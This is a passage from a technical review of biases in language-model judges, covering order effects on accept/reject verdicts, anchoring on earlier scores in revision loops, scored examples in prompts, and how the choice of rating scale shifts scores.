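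No judge without memory can produce a larger gap. If p is a proposal's acceptance rate and m is the average of these rates, the gap for such a judge is

gap = Var(p) / (29 × m × (1 − m))

The variance of p is at most m × (1 − m), and it reaches that value only if the judge gives each proposal the same verdict every time. This variance can therefore explain at most 3.4 of Gemini's 6.4 points, which leaves at least 3.0 unexplained by it. Even the low end of the interval is above 3.4.

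Differences between batches have the opposite effect. If a judge is lenient throughout one batch and strict throughout another, acceptances cluster in the lenient batch, so an acceptance is more likely after another acceptance than after a rejection. The raw gap could therefore also understate the effect of one verdict on the next.

### The model, term by term

To separate these influences, Li and Ding fitted a model of each verdict:

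log-odds of acceptance = θ + β₁Y₁ + β₂Y₂ + β₃Y₃ + γF + u

- θ is the quality of the current proposal, as this judge sees it.
- Y₁ is 1 if the judge accepted the previous proposal and 0 if it rejected it. Y₂ and Y₃ are the same for the proposals two and three places back.
- F is 1 for the first proposal in a batch, which has no predecessor, and 0 for all others.
- u is the judge's leniency in this batch, which varies randomly from batch to batch.

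Because each proposal has its own θ, the coefficient β₁ measures whether the same proposal does worse after an acceptance than after a rejection when the batches are equally lenient. This controls for the fact that the proposals left after an acceptance are weaker on average.

Li and Ding chose how many earlier verdicts to include in their statistical model of each judge. They included only the previous verdict for Gemini, and the previous three for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude. β₁ was clearly negative for all three judges, so accepting one item made a judge less likely to accept the next.

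Gemini's β₁ was −0.53, so a proposal with a 50% chance of acceptance after a rejection would have a 37% chance after an acceptance, while one with a 95% chance would still have 92%. Claude's three coefficients were −1.06, −0.38 and −0.31, so a proposal with a 50% chance after three rejections would have a 26% chance if only the last of the three had been accepted, and 15% if all three had. Claude was also far more likely to accept a proposal that came first in a batch, where the same proposal would have an 87% chance.

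Leniency varied a lot between batches, most of all for GPT-5.4-mini. A proposal with a 50% chance of a favorable verdict in an average batch would have a 75% chance in a batch one standard deviation more lenient. Every batch contained the same 30 proposals, so these differences must come from their order or from random sampling.

Li and Ding then tested the fitted models on 100 new batches of the same proposals. They simulated 500 sets of verdicts for the new orders and counted how often each pair of verdicts, such as a rejection and then an acceptance, occurred one, two and three places apart. Of the 36 observed shares, 34 fell inside the models' 95% prediction intervals, which were only 1.3 to 5.5 points wide. The model fitted to Gemini predicted all twelve of Gemini's shares, including those for verdicts two and three places apart, which supports the model's short memory. Both misses were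 for GPT-5.4-mini. The four shares for each judge and distance add up to 1, so the check is somewhat less demanding than it looks. It also gives little indication of how well the models would work for other tasks.

### Which human pattern the judges resemble

People's graded ratings tend to move towards their previous rating, as Huang and colleagues found for faces, but the successive yes/no decisions of asylum judges, loan officers and umpires tend to alternate. The language model judges also tend to alternate. Chen and colleagues found that officials alternated more after longer streaks of the same decision, and Claude's three negative coefficients imply the same for Claude.

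A tendency to use both verdicts equally often, as in Parducci's frequency principle, would also make verdicts alternate. But each verdict should then depend on the count of all earlier acceptances in the batch, and Gemini's verdicts depend only on the previous one.

Li and Ding's model can't distinguish the effect of the previous verdict from that of the previous proposal, which is usually strong if the judges accepted it. Huang and colleagues found that in people, the previous rating and the previous item have opposite effects, which a model containing only the rating would have mixed together. Li and Ding could check this by adding the previous proposal's estimated quality to their model.

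*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) isolates the effect of the previous answer. Armstrong asked 22 open-weight models pairs of yes/no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. He fixed the first answer as "Yes" or "No" and kept the rest of the conversation the same. Changing the first answer shifted the second in every model, but the direction varied. Depending on the model, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely in 12% to 100% of the question pairs. For one model, this share rose from 12% to 81% when the instructions described it as an assistant instead of a survey respondent. The figures may not carry over to judges, because the paired questions are related in meaning and don't concern the quality of texts. But they make it risky to assume that every judge will alternate as these three do.

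*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) appears to contradict Li and Ding. Twelve models gave yes/no verdicts on code, comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after a series of earlier verdicts, and Temkit concludes that the models followed the majority of those earlier verdicts. But by the paper's definition of its bias score, "yes" became 11 percentage points more likely after mostly negative verdicts and only 5 points more likely after mostly positive ones. The paper's examples fit this reading. GPT-4.1 Nano, for instance, rejected five comments every time in a fresh conversation and approved them every time after mostly negative verdicts. If the definition is right, any history made the models more lenient and a mostly positive history had the smallest effect, which agrees with Li and Ding's negative sign.

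None of these experiments shows whether a model's graded scores move towards the previous score, as people's do. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closest. Grok 4.1 Fast gave letter grades to 50 student reports, either separately or with all its earlier gradings still in the conversation. The history shifted the grades significantly and changed the students' relative standing. On a measure where 1 means perfect consistency, the grades given with a history agreed with the separate grades at 0.37 for one order of reports and 0.51 for the reverse order. Repeated runs without a history, on a larger set of reports, agreed at 0.67 or better. The paper doesn't report whether a high grade raised or lowered the next one.

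### Finding the best item

A common way to deal with order effects is to shuffle the items many times and average each item's verdicts. Li and Ding prove that, with enough batches, this finds the best item if its expected acceptance rate exceeds the runner-up's by a large enough margin. The margin their proof requires shrinks as the number of items grows. With Gemini's coefficient and 30 items, it is about two percentage points.

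Averaging works here because a better item has a higher acceptance rate in any given context, and shuffling gives all items nearly the same mix of contexts. But with few batches, the mix can be uneven by chance. Claude's fitted model predicts that, with six equally good items, Claude would accept the first 91% of the time, the second 42%, and the others slightly more than half the time. An item that came first more often than the others would therefore look better than it is.

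Li and Ding therefore propose a balanced ordering, the Williams square, which dates from 1949. For four items, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB form such a square. Each item appears once in every position and directly follows each of the others once. *The Design of Order-of-Addition Experiments* (2017) notes that an odd number of items needs two squares. Researchers have long used Williams squares with human raters, and *edibble* (2023) describes a study that used them to order Japanese compositions for assessors.

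Balanced ordering improves judges' results only slightly. In simulations with six items and 18 batches, it raised the chance of picking the best item from 48.1% to 51.2% for a judge with Claude's coefficients. It made no measurable difference for a judge with Gemini's coefficients, whose acceptance rate hardly depends on position. The benefit also shrinks with more items, since most of the unevenness is in the first position. But balanced ordering takes no extra work if the number of batches is a multiple of the number of items.

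### Comparing two groups

Developers often want to know which of two groups of items is better, such as the answers from two versions of a model. Shuffling and averaging can give the wrong result for this comparison, no matter how many batches they run.

The cause is the curve that turns quality into an acceptance rate. In the model, an item with quality θ has an acceptance rate of 1 / (1 + e^−θ) when all the context terms are zero. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Here are three invented groups of two items each:

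| Group | Qualities | Average quality | Acceptance rates | Average rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 and 4 | 2.0 | 50% and 98% | 74% |
| B | 2 and 2 | 2.0 | 88% and 88% | 88% |
| C | 0.5 and 4.5 | 2.5 | 62% and 99% | 81% |

Groups A and B have the same average quality, but A's acceptance rate is 74% and B's is 88%. Group C is better than B on average but has a lower rate. The weaker item in A is accepted 38 points less often than B's items, while the stronger one is accepted only 10 points more often, because acceptance rates can't exceed 100%. More batches would measure the rates for A and B more precisely but wouldn't remove the gap.

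For groups with modest spreads, Li and Ding show that the difference in average rates approaches

slope × (difference in average quality) + ½ × curvature × (variance of A − variance of B)

plus smaller terms. The slope and curvature are those of the acceptance curve, averaged over the contexts that occur in a batch. The curvature is negative where acceptance rates are high, so the more varied group looks worse there, as in the table. Where acceptance rates are low, the more varied group looks better.

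In a simulation, Li and Ding gave two groups of 15 items the same average quality but very different spreads. The more varied group had the higher average in 83% of runs with 30 batches and in 98% with 150. A standard test on the averages wrongly found a significant difference in 18% of runs with 30 batches and in 55% with 150. Balanced orderings didn't help, because they reduce chance variation but don't change the curve.

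In the invented groups, no verdict influences the next, so judging each item in a fresh prompt wouldn't remove this error either. Whether it is an error depends on the question. Comparing the average rates is correct for finding out which group the judge accepts more often. Li and Ding instead define a group's quality as the average of θ, which treats equal steps in log-odds as equal steps in quality. Bond and Lang's objection to averaging happiness ratings also applies to this choice of scale.

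### The model-based estimate

To compare groups, Li and Ding recommend shuffling the batches as usual, fitting the model, and comparing the groups' average θ. In the same simulation, they tried two tests based on the fitted model. A Wald test, which divides the estimated difference by its standard error, gave false positives in 4–6% of runs, close to the intended 5%. A bootstrap test, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling whole batches, gave false positives in 18% of runs with 30 batches and in 6–8% of runs with more batches.

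Li and Ding used the bootstrap test again in a simulation where each verdict depended on the previous three, but the fitted model allowed for dependence on only one. With 150 batches, the test gave false positives in 5.5% of runs, compared with 70.5% for the averages. With 30 batches, the rates were 24.5% and 26%, so the bootstrap test needs plenty of data to improve much on the averages.

*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues for replacing average win rates in pairwise comparison with a Bradley–Terry model that has extra terms for the position of the answers and for each judge's affinity for particular models.

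Li and Ding also tried their method on real data. Two statistical methods had each produced a list of pairs of related terms from statistics papers, such as topics that tend to occur together. The three judges marked the 15 pairs unique to each list as meaningful or not, in 160 shuffled batches. An earlier human evaluation had favoured the newer method, and a positive number in the table means that the result also favours that method.

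| Judge | Difference in average rates | Result | Difference in average θ | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +9.2 points | agrees with people | +2.30 | agrees with people |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.7 points | inconclusive | +1.16 | agrees with people |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.8 points | contradicts people | −0.18 | inconclusive |

The model-based estimate did better for two of the three judges, but this is weak evidence that it is more accurate. The human evaluation comes from the 2020 paper that introduced the newer method, and Li was an author of both papers. The judges also gave many pairs the same verdict in every batch; Gemini did so for 60% of pairs. The best-fitting θ for such a pair is infinite, as it is for an unbeaten item in the Bradley–Terry model, so the estimated differences depend partly on a prior assumption that Li and Ding add to keep them finite.

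Li and Ding's theory covers only accept/reject verdicts. For averages of 1–5 scores, the size and direction of the error would depend on how the judge maps quality to scores.

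## Experiments that show the judge a number before it scores

A judge's prompt sometimes includes an earlier verdict on the text that the judge is about to score. In many systems, a model revises an answer until a judge accepts it, and the score from one round can stay in the prompt for the next. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how the earlier score affects the new one.

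### A random earlier score

GPT-5.2 wrote 20 texts for the experiment: five summaries, five code reviews, five pieces of creative writing and five answers to factual questions. All were meant to be competent but not exceptional. Eight models then scored each text from 0 to 5 with a rubric, and a score of 4.0 or more counted as a pass.

The judge scored each text under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained nothing about earlier rounds. In the second, it included a note that the text was a revision. In the third, it included the note, an attempt number and a "prior score" that the researchers drew at random from 0 to 3.99. They kept this score below the pass mark because texts that pass don't go back for revision. The text was the same in every condition and the prior score was random, so the score carried no information about the text's quality, but nothing in the prompt revealed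 this.

Each model judged every text 400 times per condition. The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
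| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to 0.04 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores, though the drop for Llama-3.3-70B was tiny. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change in scores or acceptance. The wide interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5 means the effect varied a lot from text to text. Averaged over the models, scores fell by only 0.05 points for code reviews and by 0.28 to 0.34 points for the other kinds of text.

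Gemma-2-9B's scores fell much less than Llama-3.2-3B's, but its acceptance rate fell more, probably because more of its scores were just above 4.0.

Scores near 5 have more room to fall than to rise, so even a random disturbance would lower them on average. This may explain part of the effect but not all of it, because the earlier score also lowered most averages between 3.0 and 4.5. In the first condition, 60 combinations of model and text had an average in that range. The earlier score lowered it in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was −0.23.

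### Wrong labels in a compliance system

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 cases from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each case as compliant, drifting or prohibited. GPT-4.1 rejudged the 222 cases that an older classifier had got wrong. It corrected 48 when the prompt contained no earlier label and 51 when the prompt contained only the revision note. When the prompt included the classifier's wrong label, it corrected 25, which is 48% fewer than with no label.

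For the 219 cases that the classifier had labeled correctly, the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 cases that it judged correctly without an earlier label, it switched to the wrong label shown in the prompt in 17 (10%).

### Attempts to remove the effect

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two instructions that seemed likely to reduce anchoring. One told the judge to analyse the text step by step, criterion by criterion, before scoring. The other warned it to disregard any earlier scores, attempt numbers or revision notes. Both tests used a single text, a summary about relativity, with GPT-4.1 as the judge and earlier scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9.

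| Added instruction | Score without an earlier score | Score with one | Change | Rise in score per point of the earlier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

Neither instruction reduced the total effect, and step-by-step analysis made it larger.

On the compliance labels, the warning worked better than step-by-step analysis. Among the cases the classifier got right, GPT-4.1's accuracy with the warning was 74.4% whether or not the prompt contained a wrong label. With step-by-step analysis, a wrong label still lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 62.6%. Among the classifier's errors, the wrong label prevented 24% of corrections with the warning and 39% with step-by-step analysis.

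Anchoring has been hard to reduce in other experiments too. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, asked models to estimate quantities such as the weight of a pelican. Telling two small models to think carefully didn't reduce anchoring. Two models trained to reason at length anchored on 22% and 25% of the questions, compared with 27–61% for the other nine models. But DeepSeek-R1, one of those two, lost 0.27 points in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment. The surest way to avoid anchoring is to leave the earlier score out of the prompt.

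### A pull towards the number, or a sign of failure

It isn't clear that this is anchoring in the human sense. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, people could see that a wheel of fortune had produced the number. The number given to the judges appeared to be a real grade for a text that someone had sent back for revision. The judges' scores may have moved towards the number, as people's estimates do, or the judges may have treated the number as evidence that the text had already failed and so must be flawed, as a human grader reasonably might.

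Both readings predict lower scores here, because every earlier score was below the pass mark. But if the judge moves towards the number, a 1.0 should lower the score more than a 3.9, whereas if it responds only to the fact that the text failed, the two should have the same effect.

One test with GPT-4.1 favours the inference. The model gave a piece of creative writing an average score of 5.00 in the first condition, 4.80 with the revision note, and 4.36 with both the note and an earlier score, so nearly a third of the drop occurred with the note alone. The probability that the score began with a "4" rose from 7% to 100% and hardly depended on whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9.

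However, Kapetanovic and colleagues measured this only for the first digit. When every score began with a "4", the average was 4.36, so GPT-4.1 was also writing decimals, and they could have missed a shift between, say, 4.2 and 4.5. In the same test on three Llama models, Llama-3.2-3B showed a weaker version of the pattern, and the two larger models barely reacted to the earlier score.

The results for the relativity summary suggest that the earlier score pulls the judge's score towards it. Without an added instruction, GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.27 for each point of the earlier score. A straight line through the results gives a score of about 3.4 after a 1.0 and 4.2 after a 3.9, close to the 4.25 without any earlier score. A 3.9 is also a fail, so if only failure mattered, it should have lowered the score as much as a 1.0 did.

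This slope is comparable to the anchoring index from human experiments, which divides the difference between two groups' median estimates by the difference between their anchors. Huang and colleagues put the usual human value at 0.4 to 0.6. GPT-4.1's slope was below that range without an added instruction and within it when the model analyzed step by step. But a slope doesn't prove that the earlier grade influences the judge irrationally, because a judge that treats that grade as evidence should also give a lower score after a 1.0 than after a 3.9.

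The warning made the size of the number irrelevant, but the rating still dropped by 0.46 points. That drop could come from the revision note, the attempt number or the presence of a failing score. Both readings may therefore be partly right, though this result comes from one model and one text.

Failure can't explain the results for the compliance labels. The revision note alone didn't reduce corrections, and when the researchers supplied a random wrong label, GPT-4.1's agreement with that particular label rose by 7.3 percentage points and its accuracy fell by 7.8. Either a pull towards the label or trust in the earlier classifier would produce this.

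Higher numbers can raise scores too, at least when the prompt tells the judge to use them. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) had models grade 98 health research papers from 1 to 4. The prompt gave a score, supposedly from another model, and told the judge to treat it as a prior and depart from it only on substantial evidence. Each paper was graded with each of the four possible scores in the prompt. In the main setting, with Llama-3.1-8B, the final score matched the supplied one 32% of the time, and the correlation between them was 0.32. A judge that ignored the supplied score would match it 25% of the time on average, so the influence was modest even with this instruction. It was stronger in other settings, where up to 48% of the scores matched.

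An experimenter would have to show the judge a plainly irrelevant number to isolate anchoring in the human sense. Huang and colleagues did this for estimation. GPT-4o anchored on 37% of questions when it first had to say whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number, but on 13% when the prompt just mentioned an unrelated number, such as the result of a slot machine. The comparison is rough because the criteria for the two kinds of question differed, but it suggests that much of the effect depends on the number seeming relevant.

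Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment lacks such a condition and didn't include high scores. A useful test would be to show the judge an earlier score of 4.8 for a text that it would otherwise give 4.2. The judge's score should rise if the earlier number pulls it upwards, whereas it should simply not drop if the judge only lowers scores when it infers that a text has failed. Telling the judge that the number is random would then show whether it moves towards numbers that it has no reason to trust.

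Confidence may explain some of the variation between models and texts. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted anchors when they were confident and shifted toward them when they were unsure, whether or not they were right.

### Examples with scores

Developers often include scored examples in a judge's prompt. The prompt in *Taming Variability* (2025), for instance, contains a low, a middle and a high example on a scale from 0 to 100. These are meant to counter score compression, in which the judge uses a narrower part of the scale than the items' quality warrants.

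After seeing a weak example with a low score, a judge could score the next answer higher by contrast, or lower and so closer to the example's score. Li and colleagues gave judges a reference answer to the same question, labelled with a score from 1 to 5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o took turns writing the references for scores 1 to 4 and checking that they matched the rubric. With these references, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give the answer a score similar to the reference's, so any contrast effect was the weaker of the two. But the references differed in quality as well as in label. Putting different labels on the same reference would show how much of the effect comes from the number.

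A reference with a score of 5 generally gave the best agreement with human scores, even though it changed 35–49% of the scores compared with a prompt that had no reference. For GPT-4o, the correlation with human scores on two datasets was 0.57 and 0.55 without a reference, and 0.60 and 0.63 with a reference scored 5 and a majority vote over three runs. The reference probably helps because it gives the judge a good answer to compare with the one it is grading.

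An example from a different question can't help in that way. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* tested such examples on about 1,700 questions, each with one correct and three incorrect answers. The judge, GPT-5.4, scored each answer from 1 to 10 and was counted as right on a question only if it scored the correct answer higher than the other three. The examples' scores came from an earlier run of the same model.

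| Example in the prompt | Accuracy, one score per answer | Accuracy, mean of eight scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Good answer | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Bad answer | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| Answer from another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

The gains with one score are small compared with the margin of error, about two points for each figure, and they disappear when the judge averages eight scores. But this test would not detect most of an anchoring effect, because the judge saw the same example with all four answers to a question. If the example lowered all four scores equally, the same answer would still win.

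Showing a judge examples that people have rated doesn't reliably bring its scores closer to human scores either. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, gave three models such examples before asking them to score medical advice in Indian languages. The spread of the models' scores rose from 32% to 62% of the human spread, but their correlation with human scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.12. In *Jury Duty* (2026), which tested six judges on images, examples didn't widen the scores in the right direction. For Chinese images, the share of 1s and 2s stayed at 11–13%, while the share of 5s rose by four to seven percentage points.

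The balance of verdicts among the examples in a judge's prompt can matter more than whether the prompt includes examples. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B accept or reject answers to questions about videos. The prompt contained four examples with verdicts, and the model judged the same 200 answers from each of two datasets throughout.

| Verdicts in the examples | Acceptance, first dataset | Acceptance, second dataset |
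| --- | --- | --- |
| One accepted, three rejected | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two accepted, two rejected (two sets) | 55.5% and 55.0% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| Three accepted, one rejected | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human annotators | 56.5% | 63.5% |

The judge became far too lenient when most of the examples were accepted answers, but it didn't become strict when most were rejected. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tends to accept answers, so accepted examples strengthen this tendency while rejected ones must first overcome it. With balanced examples, however, it accepted about as many answers as the human annotators did, so these results don't show such a tendency. The experiment also used only one set of examples for each imbalance, and the mostly accepted set contained a different mix of question types.

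Llama-3.1-8B is also the only model whose scores didn't fall in Kapetanovic and colleagues' main experiment. So a judge can be unaffected by a low earlier score and still be influenced by other verdicts in its prompt.

### When a visible score helps

Kapetanovic and colleagues note that earlier scores can help human raters when individual ratings are noisy. The same should be true of judges, because a judge that moves towards an earlier score is in effect averaging two opinions. Suppose it reports

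new score = (1 − w) × own score + w × earlier score

where w is the weight of the earlier score. If both scores are right on average and their errors are independent, the error variance falls whenever

variance of the earlier score's error < ((2 − w) / w) × variance of the judge's own error

The slope for the relativity summary is w = 0.27, which gives a factor of 6.4. At that slope, an earlier score would reduce the error even if its typical error were about 2.5 times the judge's own.

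In Preiss and Yang's experiment, showing the judge the score that human experts had given a paper raised accuracy in all seven combinations of model and prompt, from 64% to 84% for Llama-3.1-405B. In the main setting with Llama-3.1-8B, seeing the correct score fixed 69 wrong scores but also made 51 right ones wrong. In practice, the supplied scores would themselves contain errors, because a judge is needed only when the right score isn't already available.

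Revision loops violate both conditions of the formula. If the same judge gave the earlier score, it probably made some of the same errors, and averaging doesn't remove those. The earlier score is also for an older version of the text, so it will usually be too low if the revision helped. Suppose a revision improves an answer from 3.5 to 4.1. A judge that would otherwise score both versions correctly, but gives the earlier score a weight of 0.27, reports 3.94 for the new version and sends it back for another revision.

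## Experiments that change the scale itself

Even a prompt with no earlier scores, examples or neighbouring items contains numbers, because it has to name a scale. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested the effect of changing that scale. Ten models rated 501 sentences for sentiment, from very negative to very positive, and 521 for toxicity, from harmless to hate speech. They used four scales: whole numbers from 1 to 7, whole numbers from −3 to 3, decimals from 0 to 1, and whole numbers from 0 to 100. The ten models, four scales and three prompts of different lengths gave 120 judge designs per task. People had already rated every sentence from 1 to 7, with ten raters per sentence for sentiment and 15 for toxicity, so Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted the models' scores to that scale.

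On average, a judge's mean rating differed from the human mean by only 0.11 points. But with the same model and prompt, changing the scale could shift the mean toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points.

| Scale | Distance between means, sentiment | Distance between means, toxicity | Error per sentence, sentiment | Error per sentence, toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 7 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
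| −3 to 3 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.54 |

Errors on single sentences are several times larger than the distances between means, because ratings that are too high cancel ratings that are too low when averaged.

### Negative numbers

The −3 to 3 scale inflated toxicity ratings by 0.31 points on average but barely changed sentiment ratings. It also accounts for most of the instability. Switching scales changed a judge's mean toxicity rating by 0.19 points on average and by 0.93 at most. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff left out the −3 to 3 scale, these figures fell to 0.07 and 0.29.

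They suspect that the zero on the scale causes the inflation. Sentiment can be negative, so 0 is a natural midpoint. The lowest level of toxicity is none, so a judge may give a harmless sentence a 0 even though "not at all toxic" is −3 on the scale. After conversion, that 0 becomes a 4, the middle of the 1–7 scale. If judges did this with every harmless sentence, the inflation would be far larger than 0.31, so they must do it only sometimes or shift their scores only partway from −3 toward 0.

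Schwarz's survey respondents also gave higher ratings when the lower half of the scale was negative, and for much the same reason, because the negative numbers suggested the opposite of the quality being rated, which didn't apply to them. This is one of the closest matches so far between model judges and people.

Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, found the same pattern in a larger design. They created 16 scales by combining two formats (whole numbers only, or any number in the range), four lengths (3, 5, 11 and 21 points), and ranges with and without negative numbers. Five models then scored news sentences for political leaning, film reviews for sentiment and online comments for toxicity. Jo and colleagues converted all scores to a range from 0 to 1 and compared pairs of scales that differed in one respect.

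| What changed | Average change in score | Texts that moved to another third of the scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole numbers or any number | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Length | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Negative numbers or none | 0.085 | 20.3% |

Toxicity ratings were again the most sensitive to changes in the scale. Depending on the change, 29–40% of comments moved to another third of the scale, compared with 13–15% of news sentences and 8–10% of reviews. Using negative numbers on the scale affected toxicity ratings most, and put many more comments in the top third.

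Both experiments contrast toxicity with topics that have two opposite poles, but toxicity also differs from these topics in other ways. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's data, people agreed less about toxicity than about sentiment, so judges may be easier to sway on toxicity because it is harder to judge, rather than because it is one-sided. Testing a one-sided quality that is easy to judge, such as the number of spelling mistakes, would separate the two explanations.

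The results seem to conflict on whether a detailed prompt helps. With Vaugrante and Hagendorff's shortest prompt, 45% of the toxicity judges were more than 0.2 points from the human mean, compared with 15% with their longest. A rubric made almost no difference to Jo and colleagues' results. However, that rubric split toxicity into several aspects for the judge to score, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff's longest prompt explained what each number on the scale meant and gave examples. If the problem is how judges interpret the numbers, only explanations and examples of that kind should help.

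### How much is rounding

Rounding can explain some of these changes without any psychological effect. A judge that can use only whole numbers on a three-point scale has to report an impression of 0.30 as 0, 0.5 or 1, once the scale is converted to run from 0 to 1. If impressions were spread evenly over that range, rounding to the nearest available score would change each rating by 0.125 on average and put 17% of texts in a different third of the range.

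When Jo and colleagues switched three-point scales between whole numbers only and any number, scores moved by 0.146, and rounding could account for nearly all of that. On 21-point scales, rounding should move scores by only about 0.01, but they moved by 0.078. It should also shift 2% of texts to another third, but at least 18% shifted. Some of this may be noise, because the models sampled their scores and Jo and colleagues don't subtract the changes that would occur between two runs with the same scale. But noise and rounding together would have to be large to explain the 21-point result.

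### The disagreement over the best scale

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found slightly smaller errors on finer scales. The average error per sentence was 0.44 points on the 0–1 and 0–100 scales and 0.55 on the two seven-point scales.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had twelve graduate students and six models rate 150 items on three scales, 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six benchmarks and included sentence pairs to compare for similarity, toxic statements, summaries and chatbot answers. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 only when two sets of scores are identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one set is consistently higher or more spread out than the other.

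| Scale | Reliability of the human average | Reliability of the models' average | Agreement between the two averages | Average gap, share of the scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Agreement with people was highest on the 0–5 scale, but only 0.013 higher than on 0–100, and with 150 items the standard error of each figure is roughly 0.02. The best scale also varied by task, so Li, Zhao and colleagues call for checks on each task instead of one scale for all. Agreement was highest on 0–100 for sentence similarity and on 0–10 for chatbot answers, but each of these tasks had only 25 items. Two of the six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small Mistral model, agreed best with people on 0–100.

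The two experiments are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest, because they differ in whether judges could use fractions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges had to use whole numbers on the seven-point scales, while the human averages they aimed at usually fell between whole numbers. Rounding to whole points adds an error with a variance of 1/12. If the judges' errors are roughly normal and independent of the rounding, then

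error with whole points = √(error on a fine scale² + 0.053)

This predicts that the error rises from 0.33 to 0.40 for sentiment and from 0.55 to 0.60 for toxicity. The actual errors on the 1–7 scale were 0.41 and 0.61. So the finer scales probably helped by allowing finer answers, and there is little sign that they improved the judgments themselves. Li, Zhao and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, which removes this advantage of finer scales.

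In their experiment the people changed scales too, so a drop in agreement could come from the people or the models. The models' average was most reliable on 0–10, the scale with the worst agreement, while the human average was least reliable there. The drop in human reliability was mostly among the six men, whose reliability fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, while that of the six women stayed at 0.93. The poor result for 0–10 may therefore be due more to a few of the raters than to the language models. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's human raters used one scale throughout, so every difference in their results comes from the model judges.

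A scale can also look better or worse depending on whether the evaluator cares about the size of the errors or about telling items apart. On the 0–5 scale, the models' average was closer to the human average for chatbot answers (a gap of 8.5% of the scale) than for toxic statements (13.0%), but the intraclass correlation was lower for chatbot answers (0.52) than for toxic statements (0.86). Presumably people gave the chatbot answers similar scores, so even small errors were large relative to the differences between items.

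*Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested a different task, asking models to state how confident they were in their own answers, and found that they did best on a scale from 0 to 20. Research on people, by contrast, favours five to seven categories. There is no good evidence that one length is best for judges in general. The ranking of the judges also changes with the scale. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's sentiment task, Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the top three of ten models on the seven-point scales but between eighth and tenth on 0–100.

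Averaging over scales doesn't solve the problem either. Combining three scales reduced the toxicity bias by 25%, but by less than 5% when the −3 to 3 scale was excluded. Combining three different models on the same scale worked more reliably, reducing the bias by 19% for toxicity and 28% for sentiment.

### The order of the descriptions and the symbols for the scores

A rubric usually lists the description for a score of 1 first and the one for 5 last. Li, Dou and colleagues, whose scored reference answers came up earlier, also tried reversing this list, shuffling it, or keeping the order and replacing the numerals with letters (E to A) or Roman numerals (i to v). None of these changes affects what counts as a good answer. The table shows how many scores changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 answers.

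| Judge | Reversed list | Shuffled list | Letters | Roman numerals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 23% | 18% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 31% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29% | 26% | 25% | 29% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31% | 28% | 25% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 35% | 31% | 33% |

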